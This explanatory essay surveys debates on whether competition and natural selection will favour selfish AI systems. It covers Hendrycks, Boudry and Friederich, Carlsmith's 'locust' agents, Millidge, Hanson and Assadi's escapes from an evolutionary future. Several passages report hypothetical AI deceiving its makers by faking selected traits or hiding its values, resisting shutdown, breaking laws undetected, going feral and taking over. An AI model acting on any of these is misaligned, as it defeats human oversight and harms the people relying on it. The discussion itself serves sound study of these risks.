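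The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately distinguish between two problems. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, he describes the first as competition that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race. All the competitors then have a reason to agree to stop, and he is optimistic that they will often manage it, especially with better technology. The second, harder problem arises when some competitors have an advantage because of their values and don't want to stop.

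### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a more specific argument about how AI systems will turn out:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. It needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three.
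2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems are therefore likely to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though he knows nothing about genes.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable illegal things. If the rival does better, other companies copy it or lose business. They also check their AI systems less and less, because months go by without a mistake and checking costs money. Eventually the systems design their own successors. A human generation takes decades, but many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection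 could change AI systems quickly.

One might reply that natural selection also produced human kindness. Hendrycks goes through the main explanations for this and argues that none gives AI much reason to be kind to us:

- **People return favours.** This works only while each side has something to offer. An AI that did everything better than people would gain little by helping them.
- **Animals help their relatives.** AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to us, so they might favour their own kind.
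- **Groups of cooperators beat other groups.** A group made up only of AI systems would probably beat one that also had to carry slower human members.

Very intelligent AI systems might also reason their way to morality. But Hendrycks notes that this would protect us only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Even if each of these three conditions independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only about 22%.

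### Are AI systems more like dogs than wolves?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, but object that dogs meet them too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because for generations people have refused to breed from dogs that bit them.

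They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is guiding the process. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI has been domesticated so far, because people decided what to build and release. GPT-4 didn't compete with other models in the wild and produce GPT-5 as its offspring.

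AI development differs from natural selection in other ways. Engineers can make large changes on purpose instead of waiting for small accidental ones. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model can have features from many other models that were not its "parents".

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that fierce competition between companies doesn't have to make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers won't tolerate crashes. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. He argues that even hostile governments want AI that obeys them rather than AI that pursues its own aims.

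This is a strong reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but weaker reassurance that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could do the same with AI.

Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Unlike an airline's crashes, a chatbot's flattery may go unnoticed by its users. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer approving replies, so customers could breed AI systems that seem helpful but make users less willing to apologise, even if every system stayed under human control. Hendrycks likewise lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

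A more serious possibility is that an AI understands which traits its makers are selecting for and fakes them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already somewhat selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but it could have another source. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Boudry and Friederich mention this argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper. If this argument is right, an AI could end up selfish because selection failed to remove selfishness that was already there.

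Both sides agree that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human supervision, selection could favour the ruthless ones. Boudry says Hendrycks's paper made him take this danger more seriously.

Their disagreement therefore depends largely on who decides which AI systems get copied. The more that companies let AI systems design and choose their successors, the less reassuring the comparison with dogs becomes. Boudry and Friederich argue that self-improving AI would plan its own development, so the selection would still not be blind. But the AI would then be selecting for its own purposes, which might differ from ours.

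### Can patient altruists keep up?

The argument for decoupling also applies to the music-lover, because it could keep pace with its rival by postponing its music until the competition is over. Carl Shulman made an argument of this kind in 2012, and Paul Christiano elaborated it in 2013, according to Assadi. An altruist can likewise copy whatever a selfish competitor does, then use what it gains to help others.

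Altruists might even gain ground. Suppose a selfish investor and an altruistic one start with the same amount and each earn 5% a year. The selfish one spends two percentage points of this on himself and reinvests the rest, while the altruist reinvests everything because she cares about people in the distant future as much as about those alive today. After a century, she has almost seven times as much as he does.

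This advantage comes from patience rather than kindness. A selfish person who wanted to build monuments to himself across the universe could save just as much. An altruist, meanwhile, may find it hard to make people who are suffering now wait a hundred years for help.

Carlsmith separates the work someone does from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children, for example, don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, human values could remain competitive even if human workers couldn't, provided that capable AI systems worked faithfully on people's behalf.

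Carlsmith uses Christiano's later name for the idea that good agents can copy any strategy, the "strategy-stealing assumption", and lists several ways it could fail even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or exploit anyone, so some strategies are closed to them.
- They may have to protect fragile human bodies, which a rival can threaten.
- They may spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
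- They may stop to think about whether a plan is right, and lose time.
- Bad values may simply be easier to spread by persuasion.

His most extreme example is an agent with the values of a locust, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. By contrast, the "paperclip maximiser", a standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, wants to turn everything into paperclips. Suppose an altruist and a paperclip maximiser are racing to settle 100 galaxies, and the race would burn half the resources. If they split what was left, each would get the equivalent of 25 galaxies. A treaty to go slowly and share would give each of them 50, so both have a reason to sign. A locust has no reason to sign because it wants to burn the galaxies.

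The locust might also win the race, because it can burn a galaxy's resources to travel 1% faster without giving up anything it cares about. An altruist who did the same would destroy resources she hoped to use.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks this worry is exaggerated, because there is perhaps an 80% chance that territory in space will be easier to defend than to attack. If it is, good agents could keep what they had. The commenter therefore estimates that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

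But a good defence protects only places someone has already reached. If the altruist and the locust set out together for a galaxy a billion light years away, with the altruist travelling at half the speed of light and the locust 1% faster, the locust arrives about 20 million years earlier. If defence is easy, the altruist can't then take the galaxy. The commenter separately warns that a race to launch probes could penalise people who want to reflect first. An early start might matter more than a small difference in speed, but cautious people are unlikely to start first.

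Carlsmith is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also contain cooperation and a constantly changing variety of strategies. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be very bad, because nothing would protect the weak, pleasure, or beauty when they got in the way of growth.

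### Could competition produce cooperation instead?

Millidge thinks the pessimists overlook where our values came from. Intense competition among our ancestors produced creatures who love their friends and have a sense of justice, so competition doesn't always destroy such values.

Competition can also leave more than one kind of winner. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet there are a huge number of species. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. An organism also has only so much energy, so it can't be best at everything.

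His account of cooperative values resembles cultural group selection, but it also includes inherited emotions. Cooperative groups last only if they can stop cheats. Anger makes people punish a cheat, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turn these reactions into teachable rules such as "don't steal".

The process depends on six conditions. The right-hand columns of this table combine Millidge's remarks with some judgements about people that go beyond his talk:

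| Condition | Among AI systems | Between AI systems and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible, unless one system gets far ahead | Unlikely once AI is far more capable |
| Gains from trade | Likely if they want many different things, less so if each has a single fixed goal | Only while people have something that AI wants |
| Memory and reputation | Probably better than among people | AI may remember us better than we can keep track of it |
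| Good communication | Probably excellent, if they can share internal states directly | Slow, unless people can connect their brains to computers |
| Limited computation | May fail, if they can calculate when cheating pays | True of people, perhaps not of AI |
| Cheating that someone must police | May disappear, if they can read one another's thoughts | Likely, but people may be unable to police AI |

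If these guesses are right, AI systems could cooperate very well with one another. Their cooperation with people seems much less secure, because equal power, effective policing and gains from trade could all disappear as AI improves.

Equal power matters because weaker parties can protect themselves by joining forces. Millidge points out that there is a big gap between being stronger than any other party and being stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest AI has 9.5 units of power, the other AI systems have 9 between them, and people have 1. The other systems can outweigh the strongest only if people help, so they have a reason to treat people well. If people's power falls to 0.1, the other systems can't outweigh the strongest even with people's help, so they lose this reason.

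People follow simple moral rules partly because working out every case would take too much computation. Suppose a theft brings 10 and carries a penalty of 50 if the thief is caught. Stealing is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Most people can't judge that chance accurately, so they do better to follow a rule against stealing. An AI that could judge it precisely might be honest in 99 cases out of 100 and steal in the hundredth. Millidge accepts that such an AI might not have values in the way philosophers usually understand them, even if it never met a case where stealing was worthwhile.

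He also considers whether AI systems might cooperate so closely that they merge. A pharaoh who wanted a bigger empire had to send a general, and the general might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without disloyal subordinates to manage, AI systems could form enormous "super-minds", much as single cells once formed animals. They would face a problem like cancer, in which one part begins to reproduce in a way that harms the whole. Millidge thinks a super-mind might need broadly appealing values to persuade other minds to join, but it would have less need to persuade minds that it could easily overpower.

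Several people who commented on the transcript object that competition might produce a great deal of cooperation but none of the friendship that makes people value it. They distinguish between caring about friends for their own sake and being friendly because it is useful. An ally of the second kind will betray you as soon as friendliness stops being useful. One comment compares a world where all cooperation is self-interested to one inhabited only by corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter for their own sake.

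That objection doesn't show that AI systems would lack real attachments. Human friendship presumably spread because it was useful, yet people sincerely love their friends. But another mind might produce the same behaviour through a different process, and outsiders who saw only the behaviour would find it hard to tell the difference. Human history is another reason for caution because, as one comment notes, cooperation among people did not extend to most other animals.

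### What if selection is already too weak?

The economist Robin Hanson worries that cultural drift is becoming more dangerous. He argues that for most of history, people lived in a huge number of small cultures. A culture with ruinous customs was likely to starve, lose a war or copy its neighbours. Now there are fewer distinct cultures, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of their mistakes, but values still change quickly. If most random changes to a well-adapted custom make it worse, societies will gradually become less able to sustain themselves. He sees low birth rates as an early sign of this decline.

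A simple model shows why weak selection would matter. Suppose a custom moves one point in a random direction each generation. Without selection, it will typically be about ten points from where it began after 100 generations. If selection also moved it a tenth of the way back each generation, it would typically stay within about two points of where it began. Drift can happen without bad intentions, and each step is too small to cause alarm.

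Millidge makes a similar point about slack, meaning spare resources that free someone from having to compete. He thinks slack mostly produces random changes that aren't what people value. On this view, relaxing competition wouldn't preserve people's current values.

The evidence on whether cultures are merging is mixed. Assadi mentions Hanson's view that separate national elites are becoming a single global one, and notes that countries with little else in common have adopted similar rules on human cloning. But Jackson and Medvedev found no overall convergence in values. Countries may be adopting similar laws while their citizens' values remain different.

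One can also accept Hanson's argument without sharing his alarm. A custom can be good even if it reduces a society's chances of survival. Giving women more choice about whether to have children, for example, may lower the birth rate, but that doesn't make it a mistake. Drift may also end by itself if small groups with high birth rates keep growing until they make up most of the population. Competition would then have returned, with results that most people alive today would not have chosen.

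### Three escapes from an evolutionary future

Some of these outcomes would suit almost nobody. Assadi considers three conditions, any of which could in principle let people choose their future instead.

**A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. One might form if countries gradually handed over power to global bodies, which now rely mostly on incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power but withholds aid from those it finds are building weapons in breach of the non-proliferation treaty. A world government could also form through conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. If AI caused a similar rise in a country that already had 15%, that country might be able to conquer the rest.

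The government would also have to last, because competition could start again after any collapse. If it had a one-in-1,000 chance of collapsing each century, it would have a 37% chance of surviving for 100,000 years, and only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for a million.

**Strong coordination** would let separate states or groups agree to hold back. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing without outside enforcement. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They could also watch one another for cheating.

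States find this harder because they hide information and can break promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed land. But the land might make it stronger, and it could then demand more. Technology might help, for example by detecting lies reliably or by making a country automatically forfeit money if it breaks a treaty.

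Technology can also make cheating easier. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code that seemed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly let a country pass off fakes as weapons it was dismantling. The winning program did this by changing the number of bytes the computer analysed. Two AI systems that inspected each other's code might face the same problem, especially if they understood their own workings as poorly as people understand their brains.

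**A strong defensive advantage** would let a group ignore its competitors because they couldn't conquer it. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers long had no ships that could reach them. In space, distance might have the same effect. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. A group with good values could compete hard until it was safe and then live as it liked, if it still had those values by then.

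### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi turns the three escapes into a lower bound:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The later chances of escaping competition depend on the earlier ones because the same causes may affect both. For example, if countries never form a world government because they don't trust one another, they will probably also find it harder to coordinate in other ways.

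Assadi doesn't give any probabilities, so the ones in this table are only illustrations:

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 0.01 |

The numbers in the first row imply at least a one-in-four chance of an evolutionary future. Someone who is 70% confident of a world government but accepts the other two numbers should still put the chance at 11% or more. One way to get down to about 1% is to be 80% confident of each escape, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi's main point is that dismissing the possibility requires a good deal of confidence about the distant future.

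The figure is a lower bound because an escape might exist but go unused. For example, a world government could fail to notice that competition among its departments was changing its values.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three escapes are absent. If it were only 80% likely in that case, the first row would give about 0.20 instead of 0.25. That assumption may be wrong. If Millidge is right that competition favours cooperative values, competition might lead to a world that many people would have chosen anyway, which wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. Random events could also matter more than competition.

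The figure also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI takes over before any of this can happen. If that chance were 30%, the first row would fall to about 0.17.

### What would it cost to stop competition?

A world government strong enough to stop unwanted competition would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its citizens would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson has suggested that a government without rivals might slowly decay, as old organisations and legal systems seem to do. If so, escaping competition could cause the kind of drift he fears.

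Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need substantial limits on competition, at least to contain locust-like agents, but he finds the means frightening. Somebody would have to prevent such agents from arising or stop them from growing, perhaps by restricting space travel, reproduction, new technology or weapons. People who support such controls tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get one run by incompetent officials, or by a dictator who used the threat of locusts as an excuse.

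Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted competition would lead to a future worth 40 out of 100, and that a world government would lead to one worth 100 if it worked well and 0 if it became a tyranny. The government is then the better bet only if the chance of tyranny is below 60%. But nobody knows the value of the competitive future to within 30 points. The threshold would be 90% if that future were worth 10, and 30% if it were worth 70.

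The effort might also achieve little. Assadi points out that if competition controls history more than decisions do, there is less reason to expect a decision to stop it. He suggests that coordination may be a more promising goal than a world government. An agreement among many states can leave each of them free to resist the others.

Narrower limits might carry less risk. After Carlsmith's talk, an audience member proposed allowing every kind of value except the locust's. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a few kinds of value had an unfair advantage, but that people would first have to check for other ways good agents might fall behind. A ban on a few kinds of AI would give a would-be tyrant less power than a government that controlled everything. But to enforce the ban, inspectors would need to know what every powerful AI valued, including any that had learned to hide its values.
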